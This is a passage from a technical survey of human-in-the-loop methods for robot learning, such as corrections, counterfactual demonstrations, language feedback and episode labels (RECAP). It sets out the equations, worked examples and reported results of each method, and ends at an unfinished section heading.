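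Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari games with simulated labellers who corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. The proxy reward recorded whether the score rose or fell, but not by how much. In Boxing, training on the proxy reward alone produced a score of 2, and cloning the corrections produced 21. ICoPro scored 62, close to the labeller's 66. Replacing fewer than a quarter of the corrections with random actions had little effect on performance.

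Real people then gave fewer than 500 corrections per task. In Seaquest, a submarine game whose proxy reward doesn't properly account for saving divers, the resulting agent saved 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 2.1 for an agent cloned from the same corrections. In a driving simulator whose proxy reward penalised only crashes, the car learned from the corrections to overtake at speed. It still crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for the cloned agent. All of these tasks have at most 18 possible actions, and ICoPro's method of ranking one action above all the others does not carry over directly to a continuous range of movements, such as a robot arm's.

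### SiLRI: staying close where people agree

A correction can also define a region in which the policy may search for better actions. In SiLRI, Zhao, Jin and colleagues set the size of this region for each state according to how consistently people act there. In their 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the operators moved similarly while picking up the knot but varied widely near the hook, where the task needs precision. Imitation is therefore a good guide for picking up the knot, but the robot has to work out more for itself near the hook.

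SiLRI predicts the average human action m(s) in each state and the spread σ(s) around it. The policy's action π(s) then has to satisfy

‖π(s) − m(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s)

where κ is a constant. To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the policy to minimise

[ −Q(s,π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − m(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

The multiplier λ(s) rises while the policy is outside the limit and falls towards zero once the policy is inside. When λ is 1, imitation and estimated value have equal weight. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ soon rose above 1 and later settled near 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the weight.

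SiLRI reached 90% success at least 50% faster than HIL-SERL, saving 18 minutes. On the knot task, it reached 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated. Training with a fixed imitation weight also worked well at first, but performance later declined. When the researchers moved a trash bin as the robot was about to close it, SiLRI succeeded in 93% of trials and HG-DAgger in 7%. When they moved the knot, SiLRI's success rate fell to 53%.

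Zhao, Jin and colleagues also trained both methods with a skilled operator and an unskilled one on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Late in training, SiLRI averaged about 74% and HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with HG-DAgger's results depending more on the operator. These results are only suggestive because there was one run per operator.

SiLRI treats spread as a sign of uncertainty, but people can be confident and still act differently. For example, they may pass a coffee machine on the left or the right, and the average action then goes straight into it. The large spread at least loosens the limit in that case. A bad habit shared by every operator is worse because its spread is small, so SiLRI will hold the policy close to it.

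### RLT and DSRL: practising on top of a frozen VLA

SiLRI and HIL-SERL train small policies from scratch, without using a pretrained VLA. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a VLA and keeps its weights fixed during practice. An earlier method, RECAP, retrains the whole VLA on estimated advantages. In RLT, the method *RL Token* introduces, a small network compresses the VLA's internal features into a single vector, the "RL token". A small actor takes this vector, the robot's joint readings and the VLA's proposed action chunk, and outputs an improved chunk. The actor is trained to increase the critic's value estimate while staying close to the VLA's proposal. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure and can take over control of the robot.

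The researchers applied RLT only to the hardest few seconds of each task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. In 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, RLT raised the success rate on the screw task from 20% to 65% and made some tasks up to three times as fast. The original VLA would approach a network socket, back off and try again. The trained policy pushed the plug in and wiggled it if it caught, which nobody had demonstrated. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

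*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents DSRL, which steers a pretrained policy through its random input, as FlowDAgger does. DSRL learns from rewards rather than from corrections.

### BEE: a separate limit for each direction of movement

When a person takes over, RLT replaces the stored VLA proposal with the person's action. The actor therefore trains partly on human proposals, although in deployment it will receive only the VLA's. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) keeps both actions and trains a model to predict the difference between them. Given a scene and a proposal, this model estimates how a person would correct each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint, and how much such corrections vary.

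BEE measures how far the policy's action a is from the predicted correction â by

ρ = (1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where D is the number of dimensions and σᵢ is the predicted spread in dimension i. Suppose there are two dimensions and the policy is 0.2 away from the predicted correction in each. Where the spread is 0.1, the deviation costs 0.04/0.01 = 4. Where the spread is 1, it costs 0.04. The average, ρ, is 2.02.

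In the phone-charging experiment, the limit on ρ was 0.3, so this action would be far outside it. To meet the limit, the policy could leave the second dimension unchanged and bring the first to within about 0.075 of the correction. If it matched the correction exactly in the first dimension, it could deviate by up to 0.77 in the second. As in SiLRI, a multiplier for each state controls how strongly training enforces the limit.

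The distinction between dimensions seems real. When Zhao, Yan and colleagues measured corrections to one arm's seven joints, the spread varied about threefold across the joints, so the weights varied about ninefold. A version of BEE with one limit per state did just as well at plugging in a phone charger but much worse at hanging a snack packet on a rack.

The main comparison gave every method 90 episodes of robot data on each physical task and 45 on a simulated one. For BEE and RLT, about 20 of those were human corrections recorded beforehand. DSRL got 20 extra practice episodes instead. The table shows success without help, and its last two columns show the share of training steps that a person controlled.

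| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

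BEE clearly learned more from this amount of data, but it might not stay ahead with more. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data, and it was originally trained for hundreds of episodes per task, not 70 to 90. BEE also required a lot of human effort. On the cloth task, the operator controlled the robot for almost two thirds of the training steps, and the VLA had already learned each task from 200 to 900 demonstrations.

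### ReF-HIL: a floor under the values and a fence around the actions

SiLRI and BEE both penalise the policy for moving too far from human actions. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) removes that penalty within a region of human-like actions and uses the human data to correct the critic as well.

To speed up learning from a sparse success reward, ReF-HIL trains a separate critic offline, mainly on successful demonstrations and on takeovers in which the person finished the task. This gives a reference action for each state and an estimate of its value. If the reference value is 0.7 and the main critic's estimate for the same action is 0.4, the program raises the estimate. If the estimate is already 0.9, the program leaves it alone, so the robot can still learn that an action is better than its reference value.

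Each takeover then lowers the value of up to ten preceding robot actions, which span one second at ten actions per second. The critic must rate each of these actions below the reference action. Sirius discards a similar stretch of data, while RLIF puts its whole penalty on the last step before the takeover. The lower rating also counteracts a problem in HIL-SERL, where a successful rescue raises the estimated value of the mistake before it. The person can separately mark a situation as unrecoverable, which sets its value to that of certain failure.

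An action is inside the "fence" if its learned score for resemblance to human actions in the same state is at least 90% of the reference action's score. Inside the fence, the policy maximizes the critic's value estimate. Outside it, the program replaces that estimate with one that is lower than the reference value and falls with distance, so the policy cannot favor an untested action because of an overestimate.

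Each of five tasks began with 20 demonstrations. ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, which excludes the pretraining stage. The researchers then tested each final policy in 60 episodes without help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
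| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The value reference contributed more than the fence. On the cable task, removing the value reference lowered success from 95% to 47%, while removing the fence lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the gear task, the policy did better without the fence, reaching 100% success and finishing in about half the time. The fence probably prevented the policy from making small adjustments that the operator had not made consistently.

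Another test on the cables supports removing the imitation penalty. With a penalty inside the fence, the policy reached 45% after 70 minutes, compared with 90% without one. The test used only one training run of each version.

### The same methods in other laboratories

HIL-SERL succeeded every time in its developers' tests but almost never in the table above. Each team ran its own versions of rival methods on its own robots and tasks, and the results differ widely. Zhao, Jin and colleagues measured success rates for HIL-SERL of 93% on closing a trash bin, 27% on Push-T and 0% on hanging the knot. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it failed to learn to plug in a network cable. Zhao, Yan and colleagues recorded 0% success for both HIL-SERL and SiLRI on two tasks, with the operator in control more than 90% of the time.

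Some of the reasons are known. HIL-SERL's original tasks kept the arm within a small area, while Zhao, Jin and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 cm and let the gripper rotate freely, so the robot had far more to explore. BEE's comparison allowed only tens of episodes on tasks lasting up to a minute, which the paper describes as far too few to train a policy from scratch. BEE also had to reimplement RLT because no public code existed.

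Even whether it is better to copy corrections or estimate values depends on who ran the test. In HIL-SERL's own tests, reinforcement learning succeeded twice as often as imitation, but in the table above HG-DAgger beats HIL-SERL on all five tasks. DAgger matched RLT's success rate on the network cable task, though it was slower, but on BEE's charger task it reduced a VLA's success rate from 90% to 63%. SiLRI beat HG-DAgger on Push-T by 67% to 53% in its developers' tests, but lost by 55% to 87% when Luo, Wang and colleagues ran both.

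## Counterfactual demonstrations: finding which change made the policy fail

A correction can show the mug robot how to carry this glass mug past the coffee table, but not what caused the crash, so the robot may crash again with a plastic mug. Peng and colleagues built DFA (Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation), which searches for the feature behind the failure and then asks the user whether that feature should matter.

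### From the crash to a retrained policy

On the glass mug, the method works as follows:

1. The robot tries to fetch the mug and crashes, and the user reports a failure.
2. The user guides the robot through one successful retrieval from the same starting scene.
3. A program edits that scene, for instance by making the mug ceramic, changing its colour or removing the table. It runs the unchanged policy in each edited scene and looks for the smallest edit under which the policy's actions match the user's.
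4. The program shows the user the crash next to the successful run with the ceramic mug, and asks whether the mug's material should matter.
5. If the user says no, the program copies the user's demonstration once for every other material it knows. It changes the mug in the images and keeps the actions.
6. The policy trains on the demonstration and its copies by behaviour cloning.

If the user says that the material does matter, or if no edit produces a match, the policy trains on the single demonstration alone.

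Step 3 needs the user's demonstration because the program isn't given the user's goal. Removing the mug from the scene might also prevent the crash, but the robot would then fetch nothing. The program rules out such edits by comparing the policy's actions with the user's.

### The smallest edit

Φ(s₀) is a list of the features of the starting scene, with an entry for each feature j of each object i, such as the colour of the mug. The program looks for the edit Δφ that minimises

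Σᵢⱼ 1[ Φ(s₀)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢⱼ ], subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t

Here s₀ᶜᶠ is the edited scene, and 1[…] equals 1 for each entry that the edit changes and 0 for the rest. The policy's action at step t in the edited scene is aₜᶜᶠ, the user's action is aₜʰ, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Take ε = 0.1 and some made-up results for the mug:

| Edit | Features changed | Largest difference from the user's actions |
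|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 |
| Blue mug | 1 | 0.70 |
| No coffee table | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ceramic mug | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ceramic mug and no coffee table | 2 | 0.04 |

The program picks the ceramic mug. Changing two features would give a slightly closer match, but the user wouldn't know which one had caused the failure. Without the preference for small edits, the program could replace the whole scene with one from the factory, where the policy works, and the user would learn nothing about why it failed.

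There may be more than one smallest edit. If the policy fails only when a glass mug stands in bright sunlight, changing either the mug or the light will make the policy succeed, and the search has no criterion for choosing between them. Peng and colleagues have the user check the result partly because several edits may work.

Requiring the actions to match at every step can also make the search reject a correct edit. For example, the user might steer to the left of the coffee table, while the policy, given a ceramic mug, would pass it safely on the right. Peng and colleagues suggest that other versions could compare whole trajectories. This would help when two runs differ in timing, but detours on opposite sides of the table would still look quite different.

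### One answer, thousands of examples

The largest gains come from the copying in step 5. In VIMA, a simulated tabletop where a robot arm moves objects, an object can have any of 81 colours and 29 shapes. If the user says that colour is irrelevant, one demonstration becomes 81. If shape is irrelevant too, the total is 81 × 29 = 2,349, counting the original. If the colour and shape of the object's destination are also irrelevant, there are about 5.5 million combinations.

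All these copies contain the same movements, so they teach the policy what to ignore but not new ways to move. They are correct only if those movements still work after the change. In VIMA each action is a whole pick-and-place move, which makes this plausible even for a new shape. A real gripper may need to hold a mug with a different handle differently, even though the user doesn't care about the handle. The user can say whether a feature matters to the goal, but someone also has to check that the same movements still work when that feature changes.

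Wrongly treating a feature as irrelevant does more harm than wrongly treating it as relevant. If the user wants the blue object and the program copies the demonstration across all colours, up to 80 of the 81 examples train the robot to fetch the wrong object. If the program wrongly treats colour as relevant, it loses 80 useful examples but adds no false ones. The yes-or-no question also can't capture the preference of a user who would accept blue or green but not red, a limitation that Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

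### What the user study measured

Peng and colleagues first ran a pilot with five people to find out whether users could identify the task-relevant features of VIMA scenes without help. None did better than chance. Two selected too many features because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. Given the task "put the object on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything but a pan.

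The main study had 20 participants, of whom 10% had worked with machine learning. It used VIMA and two simpler simulations: a two-dimensional navigation task, and a small maze in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Each participant saw 12 failures, for 240 responses in all. The cause of each failure was a changed object, a new distracting object, or something outside the list of editable features, such as a goal in a different place. Participants watched each failure, named the cause and said whether it should matter for the task they had been given. They then saw the counterfactual demonstration and answered again.

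Participants identified the cause of the failure significantly more often with the counterfactual in all three simulations (p < .001), and improved most in VIMA, which has by far the most features. When the changed feature mattered to the assigned task, they correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of diagnosis. The paper calls it "between-subject", which would mean separate groups, but describes the same people answering first without the counterfactual and then with it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or from seeing the same failure twice. The significance test also assumes the answers are independent, although each person gave many.

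A more basic problem is that the counterfactual scene differs from the original in exactly the feature that participants had to name, so they could find the answer by comparing the two pictures without understanding the failure any better. This is fine in practice, since the program could tell the user which feature it changed. But the 79% result is therefore more interesting, because only the user can say whether a feature should matter. Even there, participants were applying a goal that the researchers had written for them, which might be easier or harder than judging by what they themselves want.

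An oracle, a program that already knew the right behaviour, supplied the demonstrations. A real user's hand would shake and hesitate, and the policy would have to match those movements too. A larger ε would allow for these movements, but it would also let through edits that don't fix the problem.

Peng and colleagues also retrained the policies, and more accurate diagnosis led to better performance for the same amount of training data. They had the program vary the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time, instead of training on each person's own answers.

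### Searching without trying everything

DFA requires a predefined list of features that could explain failures, software that can edit them, and time to search. Peng and colleagues search exhaustively. With all four possible objects on a VIMA table, there are 432 ways to change one colour or shape and about 79,000 ways to change two, each requiring a run of the policy. To save time, they check whether an object's presence makes a difference before trying its colours and shapes. Their search also uses privileged information about the order in which to examine the objects.

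Newer methods search more selectively. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) first finds small sets of elements whose modification changes the outcome of a failed run, then generates alternatives by varying those elements. With a budget of 400 simulation runs, its method found failure-avoiding examples closer to the original than the other methods tested did in almost every setting. DeCaF, which uses earlier successes and failures to decide where to search, did about as well with few runs but not as well as the budget grew. These searches need no demonstration because they only look for a run that avoids the observed failure. However, someone must define failure in advance, whereas DFA leaves that to the user.

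Another way to save runs is to compare single actions. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, take frames from recorded demonstrations and change the lighting, the background or the objects nearby. They then ask how far the policy's chosen action moves:

d = average over t of ‖ N(aₜ in the edited scene) − N(aₜ in the original scene) ‖

N puts all dimensions of the action on a common scale. If the edit shouldn't affect the task, a large action drift, d, is a sign of trouble. In two simulated tasks, scenes with more drift had more failures, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95. Computing the drift for tens of thousands of samples took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

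The program uses drift to choose a few short stretches of edited demonstration for retraining. Since the stretches with the most drift may all expose the same weakness, it picks ones that disturb the policy in different ways. The table shows average success across 22 kinds of altered scene, with 20 selected stretches for passing a cube between two arms and 30 for stacking cubes.

| Extra training data | Passing a cube | Stacking cubes |
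|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Random stretches | 56% | 60% |
| Stretches with the most drift | 74% | 63% |
| Stretches with high drift and varied effects | 96% | 76% |
| A much larger random set | 100% | 89% |

Retraining on only one kind of change, such as lighting, left at least one other kind of scene in which the robot always failed. DFA may have the same problem, since it repairs the feature behind one observed failure. The user of the glass mug, for example, may have to repeat the whole procedure when the tablecloth changes.

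D'urso and colleagues choose edits that they already consider irrelevant, without asking a person anything. This is reasonable for shadows but would not work for the user who thinks a glass mug is a cup. A large drift can also be harmless if the new action is another good way to do the task.

### Editing a real kitchen

A simulator can change an object's material from glass to ceramic by editing one entry in a file. In a real kitchen, software has to alter the camera images instead, which image generators have made much more practical since Peng and colleagues' study. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give an image editor instructions such as "add a person close to the table". The editor produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.

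Their system, RoboART, then predicts, without running the robot, how much each change will hurt the policy. It measures how far the policy's internal representation of an edited image is from those of familiar images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of normal images flagged equals the policy's normal failure rate. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of normal images. If it flags 90% of the images with a higher table, the predicted success rate is 10%.

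Over 500 trials on physical robots, covering 12 changes, the predicted success rates for two policies differed from the real ones by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. The predictions could also be a better guide than intuition to which changes matter. Raising the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. Collecting new demonstrations under the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised success there two- to sevenfold.

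RoboART shows that software can edit real scenes well enough to find weaknesses, but a person must still write down which changes to try, and it edits only images from the start of an episode. DFA's copying step needs consistent edits through a whole demonstration. *ReShoot* (2026) makes such edits by re-rendering recorded demonstrations with different appearances while keeping the original actions. In its tests on real robots, changing a single colour was enough to make a policy trained only on the recordings fail. Adding re-rendered demonstrations raised success, even with colours absent from the recordings.

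### When a feature matters only for part of the task

DFA gives each feature one label for the whole task, although the robot may need a feature at one moment and not at another. The mug's shape matters while the robot grips the mug, and the coaster's position matters when the robot puts the mug down. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this by adding lookalike objects to simulated scenes. Without the lookalikes, a policy that places an object in a container succeeded 99.7% of the time.

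In these scenes, objects of the same colour as the target mostly disrupted picking. With three of them present, the policy picked the right object only 39% of the time, but it nearly always lifted and placed that object correctly once it had picked it. Extra containers of the same shape as the right one disrupted placing instead. With two of them present, the policy picked the right object 98% of the time but placed it correctly in only 34% of cases.

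Training on demonstrations with pasted-in lookalikes, much like DFA's copies, raised success in the hardest mixed scenes from 14% to 64%. A version that also learned where to look in each phase and received pictures of the right object and container reached 88.5%. The lookalikes affected the simpler version's internal representations less, but those representations held less information about where the container was. Learning to ignore lookalikes therefore does not ensure that a policy keeps the information it needs. On a physical arm, the full version succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with lookalikes and the original in none.

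### FLEX: correcting the features in words

A user who already knows what is wrong could skip the search and say so. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which accepts typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot in this method plans its path by maximising a reward

R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ)

where Φ(τ) lists measurable features of the path τ, such as its length or how near it comes to the laptop, and θ holds their weights. The user's words determine which features are in the list, and demonstrations determine the weights. After each correction, a language model makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

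1. ADD: if no existing feature covers the complaint, the model writes code for a new one, such as the distance to the laptop.
2. GENERALIZE: the model infers the broader intention and widens the feature, for instance from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. MASK: the model removes features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations are hard to interpret without the right features. FLEX models people as choosing a path with a probability proportional to exp(θ·Φ(τ)), so good paths are more likely but mistakes are possible. Suppose a person carries the coffee along a path of length 12 that avoids the laptop, instead of one of length 10 that spends three steps beside it. If the robot considers only length, with a weight of −0.5, this choice has a probability of 27% and looks like a mistake. Adding a feature for steps near the laptop, with a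 weight of −1, raises the probability to 88%.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in simple navigation tasks. The table shows rewards from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each column shows which edits the task required.

| Method | Add | Generalize | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
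| One unstructured request to the language model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. Each person tried three of the methods, with five rounds of corrections per method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended effects. They rated it significantly higher than the method that only removes features only for understanding their intent. The researchers had decided what participants should want, as in Peng and colleagues' study. They also showed participants the ideal path beside the robot's, but a customer at home would have to imagine the ideal path.

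The corrections were typed, and none were made on a physical robot. The researchers later combined them with expert demonstrations recorded on a real robot arm, and FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

FLEX needs no scene editor and no search through colours and shapes, and a user can name a feature that nobody listed beforehand. But it relies on the language model's common sense, so it works better for common preferences than for unusual ones. A user who won't drink from glass mugs might have to explain that more than once. FLEX also doesn't account for how much a feature matters. If the robot already keeps away from the laptop, "stay even further away" contains no new feature, so that part of the message has no effect.

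A robot that runs on a VLA may not benefit from such advice. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a prompted model wrote corrections for failed attempts, and a manual check of 50 corrections found that 44 identified the cause of the failure. But publicly available VLAs recovered from fewer failures when they received the corrections than when they tried again without them. FLEX avoids this problem by turning words into a reward and planning from that reward.

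### Counterfactual actions in TAMER

Other methods use "counterfactual" to mean a different action, a different instruction or a second attempt, and some of them have little to do with finding the cause of a failure. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* extends TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's praise and blame, by letting the trainer add an explanation after a "bad". The trainer can give either a counterfactual action, as in "turning left here would have been better than going forward", or a counterfactual state in which the same action would have been right, as in "going forward would have been good if you had been facing the goal".

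The program trains on the original "bad" and adds the alternative as a "good" example. A further term in the loss,

max(0, cos(E(s,a), E(s_cf,a_cf)))

penalises the network if its internal representations E of the two cases point in similar directions. This pushes the bad case and its better alternative apart.

In three simulated environments, counterfactual actions sped up learning, mostly at the beginning. As the agent improved, it made fewer mistakes and so received fewer explanations. Counterfactual states helped less and did no better than plain TAMER in some environments, particularly when a quarter of the feedback was random. This is probably because the agent can use a better action as soon as it returns to the same state, but benefits from knowing a better state only if it can get there.

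Extra correct examples from unrelated situations helped less than counterfactuals, which suggests that relevance matters as well as quantity. But the extra loss term was not used with those examples, so the comparison does not show how much relevance and the loss term each contributed. All the feedback came from a trained program that could name the best action instantly. A person would need time to think of one, and the experiments did not count that effort.

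### Counter-BC: what the teacher may have meant

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) uses counterfactual actions to deal with clumsy demonstrations. When a person teaching a robot arm to play air hockey hits the puck off-centre, they probably meant to hit it squarely. The method, Counter-BC, therefore treats every action within a radius Δ of the recorded one as something the person might have intended, and it doesn't need anyone to label which demonstrations were good.

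Where ordinary behaviour cloning minimises −log π(a|s) for the recorded action a, Counter-BC minimises

Σ over (s,a) in the data of Σ over a′ within Δ of a of [ −π̂(a′|s) log π(a′|s) ]

where π̂ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the radius. The loss is low when the policy confidently chooses any one action within the radius, whether or not the person demonstrated it.

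Suppose the policy gives the square hit a probability of 60%, the recorded off-centre hit 20%, and actions outside the radius 20%. The Counter-BC loss is then 0.79 and the ordinary cloning loss is 1.6. If the probabilities become 90%, 5% and 5%, the Counter-BC loss falls to 0.26 but the cloning loss rises to 3.0, so behaviour cloning would pull the policy back towards the off-centre hit.

At a single state, the loss is the same for the square hit and the off-centre one, so the policy has to learn which is better from the rest of the data. If two people in the same situation steer at 10 and 16 degrees, and Δ is 5 degrees, only angles from 11 to 15 degrees are within Δ of both. The policy can satisfy both demonstrations by always choosing one of those angles. This works when people's errors scatter around the right action, but not when everyone makes the same mistake.

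Sagheb and Losey collected demonstrations from 20 people in three simulated tasks and on a real air-hockey table, where each person played for two minutes. They trained policies on 200 to 3,200 recorded actions and tested each method 50 times. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary behavior cloning and two other methods for imperfect data, and took less time per hit.

The radius Δ should suit the size of the teacher's errors. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. A moderate Δ improved performance in simulation, but when Δ was much larger than the teachers' errors, the policy became too simple and could do worse than plain cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a small Δ and increasing it gradually. In the glass mug example, Counter-BC could smooth out a customer's shaky demonstration, but it would not help the robot identify the glass as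 the problem.

### A different instruction, or a second attempt

*CAST* (2025) changes the instruction. If a recording shows a robot putting corn in a pot and a plate is also in view, a vision-language model generates a new instruction to put the corn on the plate, and a second policy supplies the actions. This produced 500,000 new instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings without further human input.

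*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual demonstration" to mean a person's demonstration of the full task, starting from the same position as a failed attempt. If a robot drops a marker on the way to its holder, a correction shows how to pick the marker up, but not how to carry it without dropping it. The operator therefore finishes the correction, puts everything back where it started and performs the whole task.

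With these demonstrations, success at inserting the marker reached 38% after one round of retraining, compared with 14% without them. After the second round, the rates were nearly equal, at 47% and 48%. For placing a nut on a peg, success was 34% with the demonstrations and 28% without them after one round, and 54% and 40% after two. The difference disappeared by the third or fourth round. Both versions used the same number of episodes, because each demonstration replaced another episode.

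In DFA's second step, the user gives much the same demonstration. A robot that never learned about the glass could therefore still benefit from the attempt, at least early on. It needs the edited scenes and the user's answer to apply what it learned to mugs it has not seen.

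## Corrections or episode labels: what each buys for the human time it costs

Most comparisons of these methods match the amount of robot data and leave out the hours that people spent. Zhao, Yan and colleagues, for example, gave BEE and its rivals equal amounts of robot data, but the operator's share of the work varied widely between methods. A customer with one free evening is limited by their own time instead. They could spend the evening watching the mug robot and correcting it, or let it practise and mark the results afterwards.

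### The case for each

A correction gives the robot much more information than an episode label, because it supplies an action to copy at every moment. Those actions all belong to one manoeuvre, so the robot learns much less from them than from the same number of independent examples, but they show it a way to recover that it might never find by itself.

Corrections also require more from people than episode labels do. Someone has to watch the whole attempt to catch the moment when it goes wrong, and needs the equipment and skill to take over. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of how to get the most from operators' time, reports that training a good remote operator often takes weeks or even months. To put test tubes into a rack, for example, the operator has to learn to slow down before the insertion and lift the arm high enough for the tube to clear the hole.

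The operator's skill also limits what the robot can learn. In its announcement of the model *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence says that corrections work well for obvious mistakes. But the operator has to step in at the right time and act well, and it is hard to take over mid-movement and show the robot how to do the same thing slightly faster.

An episode label takes little skill to give and measures the result the customer wants, but it doesn't identify what caused that result. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, at the wrong angle and then cannot fit it into the machine. The label comes after the failed insertion, but the mistake was in the grasp. The theory of episode labels shows that an algorithm can infer the cause from enough varied attempts, but the robot has to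 make those attempts. A correction can also miss the cause if the operator steps in only at the insertion.

In an invented example, a robot makes 100 attempts of five minutes each. Someone who watches them all to correct them spends 500 minutes. Someone who looks only at the results, for five seconds each, spends a little over eight minutes, or one-sixtieth of the time.

The ratio shrinks if a person also has to reset the scene after each attempt. At a minute per reset, the totals are 600 minutes and 108. It also shrinks if one person can watch several robots. Zhai and colleagues have two people look after twelve robots. One stays at the remote controls, while the other walks the floor, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes. At that rate, 500 minutes of robot time take about 83 minutes of human work, including resets. Labelling uses much more robot time, because a person could label 6,000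 attempts in 500 minutes, but a single robot would need 500 hours to make them.

### RECAP: from one label to a score for every second

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, the paper behind Physical Intelligence's announcement, describe a method called RECAP that uses both signals. They start with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task. Then they repeat three steps:

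1. The robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert operator may correct some of the attempts.
2. A second network, the value function, trains on all the data for the task and learns to predict how the rest of an attempt will go.
3. The policy trains on the same data, with a tag on each action that marks it as good or bad.

The reward is −1 at each step before the last. At the last step, the label sets the reward to 0 for a success or −C for a failure, where C is a large penalty. An attempt that succeeds after 1,000 more steps therefore has a return of −1,000. If every attempt succeeded, the value function would predict the negative of the number of steps left.

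The predicted value falls as failure becomes more likely. If C is 5,000 and attempts where the robot grasps the portafilter at a bad angle fail 30 percentage points more often than the rest, the predicted value drops by about 1,500 at the moment of a bad grasp, long before the label arrives.

The advantage of an action compares two predictions, 50 steps apart:

A = (sum of the rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

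A is calculated over 50 steps, which take the robot one second. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 900 a second later, A = −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, and the robot is one second ahead of the first prediction. If it predicts 950, the robot is on schedule and A is 0. If it predicts 1,200 because the robot has crumpled the shirt, A is −250.

Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts, where training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they lowered the share to about 10%.

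The policy then trains on good and bad actions alike, by minimising the average of

−log π(a|s) − α log π(a|tag, s)

The first term trains the policy on what happened in each state, and the second trains it on how good and bad actions differ. Instead of choosing α, Amin and colleagues omit the tag from a random 30% of training examples. In use, the policy no longer needs the value function. It always receives the positive tag, so it produces the kind of action that had that tag in training.

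Weighted behaviour cloning, by contrast, learns little from low-weight actions. When Amin and colleagues tested one such method on T-shirt folding with the same data, it succeeded at a reasonable rate but was much slower than RECAP. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also performed much worse than RECAP.

RECAP tags every corrected action as positive, whatever the value function predicts. If an operator fumbles with a sleeve for three seconds, the policy learns the fumbling as good behaviour. The rule also weakens the theory behind the method, which shows that following the positive tag improves on the mixture of behaviour in the data if the advantages are exact and the tags depend only on them. Tags on corrections don't meet the second condition. In the 2025 RECAP paper, Amin and colleagues call the rule reasonable if experts always correct well. *Learning from Fleet Experience*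 keeps the rule when it uses RECAP as a baseline.

### What each signal contributed

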